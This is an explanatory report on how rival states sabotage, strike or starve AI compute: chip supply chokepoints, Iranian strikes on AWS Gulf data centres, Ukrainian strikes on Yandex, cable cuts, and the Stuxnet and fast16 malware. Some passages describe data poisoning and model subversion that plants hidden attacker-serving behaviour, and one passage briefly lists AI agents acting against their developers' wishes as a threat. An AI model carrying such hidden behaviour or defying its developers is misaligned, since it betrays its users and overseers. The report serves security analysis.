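# Sabotage, supply pressure and defence: protecting AI chips and digital infrastructure from rival states

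## What can a rival interfere with, and how?

Developers build and run AI systems on *AI compute*, meaning the chips, servers, networks, power and cooling needed to do the calculations. Governments increasingly count this equipment as part of national strength, and a state that wants to hold back a rival can try to damage the rival's equipment, tamper with it or restrict its supply. *Sabotage* means deliberately damaging a rival's system or degrading its work, whether openly or in secret. Withholding supplies is usually a matter of trade policy, and few people would call it sabotage, but it still leaves the rival with less computing power than it planned for.

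### From ore to model weights

The AI supply chain has no agreed boundaries. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, defines it as the physical and virtual resources used to develop and deploy AI models. She warns that governments can't set priorities if the definition is too wide and will miss risks if it is too narrow. The hardware part, at least, is fairly easy to trace.

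Chipmaking begins with materials, including refined silicon, tungsten, gallium and helium, and one country dominates the supply of several of these. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put China's share of the world's primary gallium at about 99 percent. Gallium is not rare, and refineries can recover it while processing aluminium ore. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it.

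What would losing it cost? Akimitsu starts from a standard result about input prices:

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

Here C is the cost of making a product, p is the price of one input, and θ is that input's share of the cost. If a metal makes up a tenth of one percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by about a tenth of one percent, which is too little to notice. But if the chipmaker cannot get the metal at all, it cannot make the chip. Akimitsu therefore concludes that the danger comes almost entirely from losing the input rather than paying more for it.

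Losing a supplier with a large market share does not necessarily cause a crippling shortage. Qatar supplies about 30 percent of the world's helium, a by-product of natural gas, and Iranian attacks in 2026 forced it to halt production. Fortune (2026) described Asian chipmakers as on edge that March, but their plants kept running on stored helium and other suppliers, as Morningstar reported in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*.

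*Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, a US Geological Survey study, estimates that a complete stop to Chinese exports of gallium and germanium, both chip materials, would cut US GDP by $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. The central estimate is about a hundredth of one percent of the $29 trillion US economy. Makers of semiconductor devices would bear more than 40 percent of the loss. The estimate covers only American output, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so it is a poor guide to how a cut-off would affect AI.

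A rival can also interfere with the factories that make AI chips. An *AI accelerator* is a chip, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), built for the arithmetic of AI. The American firm Nvidia designs the great majority of them and relies on foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, the leading one being Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). By Akimitsu's figures, Taiwan has 92 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of plants that matter for AI chips at fewer than 20. These plants print their finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. If ASML stopped selling them, existing plants could keep running for a time, and the main effect would be on plants not yet built. Losing a working plant is worse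 because its owner loses many years of future chips as well as the current batch, which follows from how *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats chip factories.

A processor also needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks several memory chips beside the processor, and three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make essentially all of it. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC does about 90 percent of this work. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that packaging used to be a routine last step but now determines speed, heat and how many usable units the expensive parts yield. A shortage of either memory or packaging leaves working processors unused. Contractors such as Hon Hai and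 Wistron build the finished units into servers, and fast networks connect thousands of servers to work on a single problem. Without the network, each server still runs, but the cluster cannot train a large model.

All of this ends up in an AI data centre, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, defines as one or more neighbouring buildings with a shared owner or operator and hardware specialised for AI. The chips are the most expensive item inside, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Their power and cooling depend on *operational technology*, the control systems that run physical equipment. A hall without cooling has to shut down even if its chips are undamaged. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is an optimistic guide to replacement time, because chips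 and electricity also have to be available, and a typical new American generator waits about five years for a grid connection, by Akimitsu's figures.

A data centre's most valuable product is a file of *model weights*, the numbers that make up an AI model. The long computation that produces them from data is called a *training run*. In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), Timothy Clancy of the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, collected training times for thirteen notable models of 2025. The median was 1,572 hours, or about 65 days. Developers save their progress during a run, so they need not lose the whole run if it is interrupted, but they might if an error goes unnoticed until the end. Finished weights are easy to copy, and a model survives a fire at one site if its owner has a copy elsewhere.

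### Four kinds of interference, and espionage

Sorting interference by what the victim loses is clearer than sorting it by the attacker's tools, because hackers can break machines and a bomb can interrupt a service.

In *physical destruction*, the victim loses the machines. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 are an example. A hacker could also destroy equipment by taking over the operational technology and running the equipment until it burned out.

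*Intrusion and disruption* interrupts the service. An attacker gets into the network and shuts systems down or locks the operators out, or floods the connection with traffic. The hardware survives, and the service comes back once the operators have cleaned up, which may take hours or months.

*Corruption* undermines the victim's trust in a system's results. An *integrity attack* leaves the system running but makes its output wrong, and a victim who finds one bad result has to wonder about all the others. One version is *data poisoning*, which plants material in the training data so that the model misbehaves. Another is a *hardware trojan*, a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuits. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks on models into two types. Model sabotage, a narrower use of "sabotage" than this report's, makes the model less capable. Model subversion gives the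 model hidden behaviour that serves the attacker, though it may otherwise work well.

*Denial of supply* takes away the victim's future capacity, such as the next generation of chips, spare parts and rented computing, without damaging anything the victim already owns. It works best at a *chokepoint*, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that one state can cut it off. States usually do this through export controls.

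Security specialists use an older scheme, the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which Banerjee and Aarne apply to AI. Destruction and disruption are attacks on availability, and corruption is an attack on integrity. Denial of supply does not fit this scheme well, because the triad describes systems that already exist.

Espionage breaches confidentiality by copying information without damaging it. If a state steals a set of model weights, the owner's copy still works. The owner loses its exclusive hold on the model, which may be worth billions, but loses no computing capacity. In practice, spying and sabotage are hard to separate, because an intruder who can read a system can often change it too. Banerjee and Aarne's report opens with a fictional example set in 2028. Chinese operatives steal employees' credentials at an American AI company, study how the company filters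 its training data, and then flood public code repositories with poisoned data that will pass the filters. The poisoning would be impossible without the espionage that precedes it. States also practise *pre-positioning*, gaining hidden access to a network now in order to disrupt it in a later crisis. A defender who finds such an intruder cannot easily tell whether it intended to spy or to cause damage.

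Banerjee and Aarne think a state is unlikely to try to degrade a rival's models at current capability levels. They see no urgent race between the United States and China for artificial general intelligence, and they do not think AI is yet instrumental to weapons development. They expect their assessment to change as AI moves into weapons. Their doubt is about attacks on models and does not imply that data centres within range of drones are safe.

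### Who interferes, and who gets caught up in it

States have the money, patience and legal powers to interfere. They often work through proxies, such as criminal groups or nominally independent hackers, which lets them deny responsibility. Insiders, meaning employees and contractors with legitimate access, can do damage for a state or for their own reasons. Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorist organisations and AI agents that act against their developers' wishes.

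Companies are harder to place because the same company can be a victim, a defender and an instrument of pressure. Most developers of frontier AI do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the big cloud firms, which rent out computing. Sometimes the owner is a competitor. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic also uses. Amazon is a victim when drones hit its buildings, and a defender because it runs the guards, networks and backups its customers rely on. It would become an instrument of pressure if a government with jurisdiction over it ordered it to cut off a foreign customer, which such a government could do. Akimitsu calls this the "chokepoint effect", a term from the political scientists Henry Farrell and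 Abraham Newman: a state with authority over a central node in a network can deny its adversaries access to it.

The chips' security features have the same ambiguity. *Attestation* is cryptographic proof that a device is genuine and runs the expected software. *Location verification* checks where a chip is, by inspection, declaration or timed signals. An *off-switch*, which critics call a kill switch, stops a chip from working unless somebody has authorised it. A buyer might welcome attestation as protection against tampering but see an off-switch in foreign hands as a threat. AI developers can grade their own protection by *security levels*, from SL1, which should hold off amateurs, to SL5, which should hold off the most capable states.

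### How concentrated is AI compute?

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's market share as a fraction, adds up the squares and multiplies the total by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu gives EUV lithography 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Cloud services score 1,410, but that figure uses revenue as a proxy for computing capacity.

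The cloud figure is not reassuring, because the index is based on firms, and a rival state cares at least as much about which countries those firms belong to. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, though its estimates do not capture every owner. These five companies compete hard with one another, but all are subject to US law.

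The compute is also concentrated in few places. Training works best when very many accelerators can exchange data quickly, which favours enormous single sites. Clancy and Naugle added their own estimates of water use and floor space to Epoch AI's data on eleven such sites in the United States and China. Six of these sites appear below. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator.

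| Site | H100-equivalents | Direct power (MW) | Capital cost (2025 US$ billion) | Cooling water (litres per hour) | Floor space (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 471,566 | 751 | 23.97 | 458,110 | 54,000 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 475,704 | 614 | 19.60 | 374,540 | 55,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Georgia | 436,569 | 506 | 13.84 | 308,660 | 50,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 168,128 | 474 | 15.12 | 289,140 | 19,000 |
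| OpenAI-Oracle Stargate, Texas | 254,674 | 295 | 8.00 | 179,950 | 29,000 |
| xAI Colossus 2, Tennessee | 280,838 | 279 | 8.90 | 170,190 | 32,000 |

Clancy and Naugle give the water figures without a unit of time, but their calculation (0.61 litres per kilowatt-hour times the power) yields litres per hour at full load. Their floor space estimate is even rougher, because it treats H100-equivalents as actual H100s in cabinets of 32. Even so, the eleven sites together hold about $143 billion of capital on roughly a third of a square kilometre of floor.

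The figures are also out of date. By November 2026 New Carlisle had reached about 1,037 MW, Colossus 2 about 946 MW and the Texas site about 824 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The newer site figures are also estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

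Clancy and Naugle wanted the numbers for a model of AI as an instrument of national power. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and compare it to air power, where a country that flies imported aircraft depends on whoever builds them. The model adds up computing power from the server cabinet to the data centre to the nation. Sovereignty is the share of the national total that comes from the nation's own sources, so a country that rents half its compute from abroad scores 0.5. A second ratio measures the same share for frontier models.

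Growth in the model depends on accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, which take different amounts of time to expand. Growth can therefore stall in a country that has plenty of chips but too little electricity. Older data centres provide little spare capacity, because racks above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling and most older buildings are difficult to convert.

The model treats two rivals symmetrically. Each tries to expand its own inputs and can try to degrade the other's through force, cyber operations, economic coercion, diplomacy and information campaigns. *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), the claim that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance and so deter it, starts from the same premise. But the rivals are not equally exposed. Ten of the eleven sites are American, while China dominates gallium and much of the world's mineral refining. Clancy and Naugle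 say that natural advantages influence which of these actions a nation takes, but they have not quantified those advantages, and their model is a causal diagram that has not yet been turned into a simulation.

It also leaves poisoned training data and compromised accelerator supply chains to later work. The omission matters because data poisoning can take little effort. Help Net Security noted in *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant however large the training set grows. The model's main measure is also calculations per second, so a nation whose chips carried trojans, or whose best AI model had learned from poisoned data, could still run at full speed and show no loss.

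## What has happened when data centres and cables were physically attacked?

A drone strike on a data centre is much harder to hide than poisoned training data, but its effect on AI can be just as hard to measure. In 2026 Iran, the United States, Israel, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres. People noticed the loss of banking, taxi and payment services almost at once. Whether any country lost much AI capability is still largely guesswork, because the data centres' owners have said little about the chips inside.

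### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Early on Sunday 1 March 2026, an Iranian Shahed drone hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran was retaliating for attacks by the United States and Israel, and struck both Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. Czech public television (ČT24) reported in *Datacentra poprvé čelí fyzickým útokům* that the strike started a fire, the power had to be cut because of it, and the water used to put it out did further damage. Iran also hit a second AWS facility in the UAE, and a nearby drone strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

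Customers around the Gulf lost banking, payments, ride-hailing, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. AWS normally protects against such outages by dividing its cloud into regions and each region into *availability zones*, clusters of one or more data centres, so that a customer with copies of its systems in several zones can carry on when one fails. But Filip Staněk of the Czech national supercomputing centre told ČT24 that by mid-March two of the three UAE zones were out.

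Amazon's Bahrain region failed more slowly. After the first zone went down in March, Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Most had done so by April, when a second zone failed and the whole region went offline, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore anything customers had hosted only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region, according to its statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). This is a broader loss than the two sites that news reports often describe. A customer who had spread copies across several Bahrain zones, and nowhere else, would have lost all of them. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain was more than its multi-zone services were designed to withstand.

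Six months after the first strikes, neither region was back to normal. Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE and working on the other two zones there, and it promised Bahrain customers only a further update in early 2027. By then, most customers were running again in other regions, from backups or from copies they could still reach. Amazon also stopped billing in the affected regions and had issued $150 million in credits by the end of April, according to *Cloud není připraven na válku*, an article on the Czech web portal Centrum.cz.

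Other Iranian attacks are less well documented. The Bulgarian weekly Banker's *Нов метод на война* (2026) notes that Iranian media reported on 2 April a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai, which the Dubai authorities denied. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site in a missile strike. Amazon's cloud region there had been offline since April, so the July strike cannot have caused the outage, and in September Amazon attributed the loss to the earlier damage.

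The reasons given for the July attack also differ. Centrum.cz describes it as retaliation for an American strike on an Iranian nuclear facility. *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, cites an Iranian Telegram post saying that Amazon provided cloud services to US military intelligence. Iran had justified the March strikes in similar terms. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

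Amazon acknowledged losses of customers' data and computing resources. Banker values a hypothetical data centre with 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors at more than $6 billion, but that figure does not indicate the value of what burned in the Gulf.

The clearer harm to AI there is to planned data centres. On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies and threatened to destroy one data centre for each "terrorist attack" in Iran. The list included Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, which are working with OpenAI on Stargate, the large AI data-centre project in the UAE. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project and considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings. Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer, had already paused all its Middle East investments after Iranian fire damaged one of its facilities,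 according to *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026), a news report reposted on reallyducksoup's blog.

Iran repeated the threat in December. *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* (Warwick, 2026) reports that Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, promised to strike AI data centres if the war with the United States resumed. He told CNN that Iran had a list of American economic targets in the region (*After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad*, TechSpot, 2026). His threat therefore concerned American facilities in the Middle East, and he did not claim that Iran could reach the much larger AI sites in the United States.

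### Strikes inside Iran

In the same war, American and Israeli forces also struck data centres in Tehran linked to the Revolutionary Guards, according to *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the Ukrainian agency UNN. iDNES.cz mentions American fire on only one Iranian centre. Both accounts could be right if Israel hit the others, but the number of sites is uncertain.

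聯合新聞網's *軍事攻擊…資料中心新風險*, a Taiwanese summary of CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), reports that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region by early August. The figure counts buildings, so a second strike on the same Bahrain site does not raise it, and it excludes any attacks Israel carried out alone.

### Russia and Ukraine

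Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres in September 2026. It claimed that they were supporting Ukraine's armed forces (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). The strikes damaged at least six data centres and equipment belonging to the telecoms companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. One attack on 23 September disrupted fixed-line internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv.

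The same day, a Russian strike destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to MiroHost, a web-hosting company. Only about one customer in twenty was affected, because MiroHost had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia (Stokel-Walker, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*).

Ukraine responded in October with drone strikes on Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine as well as taxi, payment, online shopping and cloud services. The drones hit three of the company's six data centres in four days. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) collects the company's statements on each site, and *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (Meduza, 2026) describes the state of the buildings. Two more attacks followed, on a bank and a social network, according to *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*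 (Associated Press, 2026).

| Date in October 2026 | Operator and site | Reported effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire; operations "completely halted" | Benson |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules knocked out | Meduza |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Whole site offline | Benson |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Drone strike; extent undisclosed | Associated Press |
| 18 | VKontakte, St Petersburg | Drone strike; extent undisclosed | Associated Press |

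It was at first unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit the data centre at Sasovo or the machine-tool plant that houses it. Videos appeared to show a fire at the plant, which Britain had sanctioned for its work with Russia's defence sector. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, later acknowledged attacks on Russian data centres and called them a response to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian ones. His statement makes it unlikely that the data centre was hit by accident, though Ukraine may also have wanted to damage the plant.

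Accounts also differ somewhat on the Balakovo site of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Associated Press calls it a data centre and AI hub, while Mint's *Decoded* describes it as still under construction. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* reports that a senior company representative said the strike had not affected operations. An unfinished building would fit all three accounts, because Sberbank could lose future computing capacity without its customers noticing.

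Connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70 percent of normal after the Sasovo strike, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks, and collapsed again on the morning of the Vladimir strike. People couldn't order taxis, collect parcels, use Yandex Pay or open their email. Some smart-home devices stopped working, and the outages reportedly forced Russian arbitration courts to cancel or postpone hearings. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, but the company hasn't said how many of them lost service.

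Like Amazon, Yandex had planned for a smaller disaster. It had run drills for the loss of one data centre, but three were damaged. It began moving work to its other sites on the first day, but customers could not always obtain new computing capacity, and it had not restored normal operation by 12 October. After the Vladimir strike it told cloud customers to consider recovery plans that did not depend solely on switching between parts of its own cloud, and it arranged for three competitors to help them move. One of these was VK Cloud, so some customers may have moved to the group that also owns VKontakte, the next victim.

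Yandex also changed its terms of service on 10 October to exclude liability for drone strikes and other attacks. A business that lost several days of sales may therefore have trouble claiming compensation, and it also faces the cost of moving.

By 22 October Yandex said it had restored most of its key cloud services, though Associated Press still described lasting disruption. Repairing the buildings is expected to take far longer. Industry sources told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that server repairs could take up to six months, according to a repost by Freedom Bunker, *Russian Tech Giant Yandex’s Connectivity “Collapses” As Kiev Targets Data Centers* (2026). Most of the experts Associated Press consulted expected months, if not years. These are outsiders' forecasts, and Yandex itself said it was very difficult to give a date.

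Russia's rules made the damage worse by requiring companies to store data inside the country, whereas Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied states. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Internet Protection Society, a Russian activist group, expects the strikes to push Russian companies to rent computing abroad, most likely in Europe.

### How much did Russia lose in AI?

The argument that Ukraine's strikes damaged Russian AI as well as shopping rests on three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its models. Yandex reportedly kept two at Sasovo and the third, Galushkin, at Vladimir, so all three were in buildings that the strikes shut down. All three have ranked among the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, and one once ranked 19th.

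They run on Nvidia A100 chips, which are difficult to replace. Russia has struggled to obtain advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it now faces a worldwide shortage of high-end processors as well as sanctions. Cyber policy researcher Oleg Shakirov pointed out that most data-centre equipment in Russia has to come from abroad.

Nobody outside Yandex knows whether the machines survived, and the company has not disclosed any damage to them. Satellite images indicated serious damage to the buildings. Klimarev doubts that much inside is intact, since soot is bad for electronics. That is a reasonable guess, but he has not inspected the halls. Shakirov was more cautious, inferring significant damage because two sites were still offline but saying that the real scale remained unknown.

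Klimarev concludes that the strikes put Russia "far behind in the AI race". Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes the weaker claim that Russia was already years behind the United States and China and that the strikes will probably set it back further. Mint, drawing on his analysis, calls the long-term effect uncertain.

Martin's version fits the evidence better. The three Yandex sites together had a capacity of about 115 megawatts, much of it serving ordinary cloud customers. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site draws about nine times as much. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, and later generations have replaced it at the frontier. Losing these machines would hardly change Russia's position relative to the leaders, because it was not close to them. The loss could still do serious harm within Russia, where Yandex has few obvious ways to buy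 replacements.

The damage to Yandex's AI work may be limited. If the company has copies of its model weights elsewhere, it has lost only the means of training new models. Some of the chips may be repairable, and Yandex might also rent computing abroad if a foreign provider is willing and sanctions allow it. So far, the disruption to everyday services is well documented. The strikes have plausibly also set back AI research, but that effect has not been measured.

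### Did the strikes silence Russian bots?

Within days of the first strike, many people on social media believed that Ukraine had also knocked out Russia's propaganda accounts. The belief started with data from Cloudflare, an American company that handles a large share of the world's web traffic. On the day of the Sasovo strike, automated traffic from Yandex's network fell to about 57 percent of its peak, according to Freedom Bunker. *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (Collins, 2026) brought the drop to a wider audience.

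Cloudflare uses "bot" for any program that visits websites automatically. That includes the crawlers that constantly fetch web pages for Yandex's search engine to index. The crawlers would have stopped when the data centres lost power, so Cloudflare's figure would have collapsed even if Yandex's network had never hosted any fake accounts.

Users of X then pointed to Reddit, where some forums had become much quieter. One post said activity on an Irish politics forum had fallen by as much as 80 percent, and others reported similar drops in American and German forums. This is better evidence than the Cloudflare figure, because propaganda accounts might be active on Reddit. But it shows only that activity fell after the strikes. It doesn't show that the missing users were Russian, or rule out other causes such as automated programs that collect Reddit posts.

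Cloudflare later found that bot traffic had moved to other hosts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*. UA.News, citing Politico, reported that independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation campaigns. The strikes may still have briefly interrupted some campaigns.

### Submarine cables

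Mint notes that renewed fighting in the Gulf could also threaten the submarine cables that connect the region's data centres. Cutting a cable leaves the computers intact but can slow or block access to them. A cut would have little effect on a training run, which normally takes place inside a single site, but more on customers who use a finished model from another country.

The main difficulty with cable damage is establishing whether it was deliberate. Ships damage cables by accident every year with anchors and fishing gear, and a dragging anchor does the same harm whatever the crew intended. In February 2024 Yemen's Houthi movement hit the cargo ship Rubymar with a missile in the Red Sea. The crew abandoned the ship, and American officials believed that its trailing anchor cut three cables as the ship drifted. The Houthis denied targeting the cables, and the drifting anchor is enough to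 explain the damage.

In November 2024 two cables in the Baltic Sea broke within about a day of each other, one between Sweden and Lithuania and one between Finland and Germany. The Chinese bulk carrier Yi Peng 3 was the obvious suspect because it had passed over each cable at the time it broke. Many officials also thought the breaks looked deliberate because they were so close together. Sweden's accident investigators could not establish whether the ship's crew had released the anchor on purpose or failed to secure it. Repairs were quick, and the cable to Germany was working again by the end of the month.

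A month later the tanker Eagle S, carrying Russian oil, damaged a power cable between Finland and Estonia and four telecommunications cables. The power cable was out of service until June 2025. Finnish prosecutors argued that the ship's officers must have realised they were dragging an anchor, while the officers blamed faulty equipment. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction over damage outside Finland's territorial waters.

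Swedish prosecutors ruled out sabotage by the Vezhen, a cargo ship that damaged a cable between Sweden and Latvia in January 2025. They blamed bad weather, defective equipment and poor seamanship. By contrast, a Taiwanese court in June 2025 sentenced the Chinese captain of the Hong Tai 58 to three years in prison for deliberately damaging a cable to the Penghu islands. The verdict does not show that the Chinese government told him to do it.

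## Can a state corrupt another's computing without being noticed?

The victim of an integrity attack may not notice it, and so may keep spending money on work that is already spoiled. A broken cable is easier to detect because its owner knows at once that something is wrong, even if nobody can prove who broke it.

Suppose a developer saves its progress once a day during a 65-day training run. A power failure on day 20 would set it back by at most a day's work plus the time the repair takes. But if somebody corrupts the calculation on day 20 and the developer notices only at the end, 45 days of computing are wasted. The developer must also work out when the corruption began, because it can only restart from a saved copy it trusts. The damage is greater if people have already acted on the result. In the fictional attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, an AI company learns that its coding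 model is compromised nine months into the attack, and by then nobody can tell which of the software the model wrote is safe.

Some wrong answers do less harm than this. A bank, for example, would probably prefer one bad forecast to a week without its payment system. Hidden corruption does the most harm when a calculation is both hard to repeat and hard to check against the real world. Weapons research often meets both conditions, and the two best-documented cases of such sabotage concern nuclear programmes.

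### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning tubes that separate uranium isotopes, at Iran's Natanz plant. An early version manipulated valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, as the journalist Kim Zetter recounts in *Countdown to Zero Day*. Later versions changed their speed. Meanwhile, the software fed the operators false readings that showed the machines working normally, which gave it time to do the damage.

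*Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, published on Zetter's own site, Zero Day, argues that the attackers who targeted centrifuges at Natanz wanted small, repeated losses that engineers could not trace to a cause, rather than the destruction of every centrifuge at once. These losses would slow enrichment and buy time for negotiations. By its account, the attackers registered internet domains for the operation in November 2005 and tested the sabotage code in the United States in early 2006. A mole working with Dutch intelligence installed it at Natanz in autumn 2007. It ran undetected for about three years, and security firms discovered it only because it had spread to computers outside the plant and made them crash.

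Strong evidence links the attack to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted to it. Anderson and Sadjadpour, who study Iranian cyber operations, describe a joint operation called Olympic Games, which a New York Times reporter made public in June 2012.

According to Zero Day, after the sabotage was exposed, Iranian engineers lost confidence in their equipment and began to suspect sabotage behind any glitch. An attacker can therefore benefit even when its sabotage is discovered.

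### fast16

*fast16*, published in April 2026 by the American security firm SentinelOne, describes a sabotage tool whose developers compiled its main parts in the summer of 2005. A copy had sat in VirusTotal, a public database of suspicious files, for nearly a decade, and almost no antivirus product flagged it.

Once inside a network, the malware fast16 spread to other machines, but it did not install itself on computers with any of 18 security products. It waited for certain engineering programs to start, then altered their code as it was loaded into memory, so that the programs produced wrong numbers. The copy of each program on disk was unchanged, so inspecting it would have revealed nothing wrong.

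An engineer who doubts a result will often rerun the calculation on another computer. SentinelOne infers that fast16 spread through a facility so that the other computers would give the same wrong answer.

SentinelOne could not identify the target software for certain. It searched old programs for the code patterns that fast16 looked for and found three candidates: LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese program for modelling water. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA and added a similar program, AUTODYN. The tampering began only in full-scale simulations of high explosives, and only when the simulated material became so dense that Symantec judged it had to be uranium inside an imploding weapon. Few people other than weapons designers would run such a simulation, which is good evidence that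 fast16 was meant to disrupt their work.

The victim's identity is less certain. The physicist David Albright told Zero Day that the timing, the focus on uranium and the access required all point to Iran, but that he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The article says that nuclear experts are "certain" it was Iran, which is stronger than Albright's quoted remarks. Iranian researchers used both programs in that period. However, American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the developers compiled this sample. Israeli and German agencies believed that the work had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations in place of physical tests. If he is right, the engineers had little to check their simulations against.

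The main clue to who wrote fast16 is a list of file names that leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2017. The list gave the agency's hackers instructions for what to do if they found other intruders' software on a machine. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". This shows that the NSA knew about fast16 and wanted its staff to leave it alone, which fits either an American tool or an ally's. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* says that the United States may have developed it and that attackers used it in 2005. The second claim goes further than the evidence, because the developers compiled fast16 in 2005 but nobody outside the operation knows when they released it.

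Symantec found instructions in fast16 for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added support for an older version after supporting a newer one. One explanation is that the engineers saw strange results, blamed the software and went back to the older release, which the attackers then targeted too. This is only an inference from the order of the code, but it suggests that victims may notice a problem long before they suspect sabotage. Albright expects that fast16 wasted time and damaged morale in this way, and he highly doubts that its false numbers ever reached a finished device.

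### A Chinese reading of fast16

The Chinese security firm Antiy published its analysis of fast16, *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, in late April, before Symantec's results came out. The analysis praises SentinelOne's technical work and accepts most of its findings, but says that the US government was responsible, which SentinelOne had only hinted at. It also treats fast16 as a military attack rather than spying, because US military doctrine counts manipulating data as an attack.

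Antiy is right that the fast16 and Stuxnet projects overlapped, and Zero Day reached the same conclusion. SentinelOne dated fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, but it was counting from Stuxnet's exposure in 2010, and preparations for Stuxnet were already under way in 2005.

Later findings support Antiy's account of the damage less well. Antiy envisions collapsing bridges and failing dams, partly because PKPM and MOHID were on the list of candidate targets, but Symantec has confirmed neither. SentinelOne had also raised the possibility of catastrophic damage. Antiy also says the changes were tiny, often beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, but Symantec found code that could gradually reduce a reported value to a tenth of the true one or less, which an expert might well have noticed.

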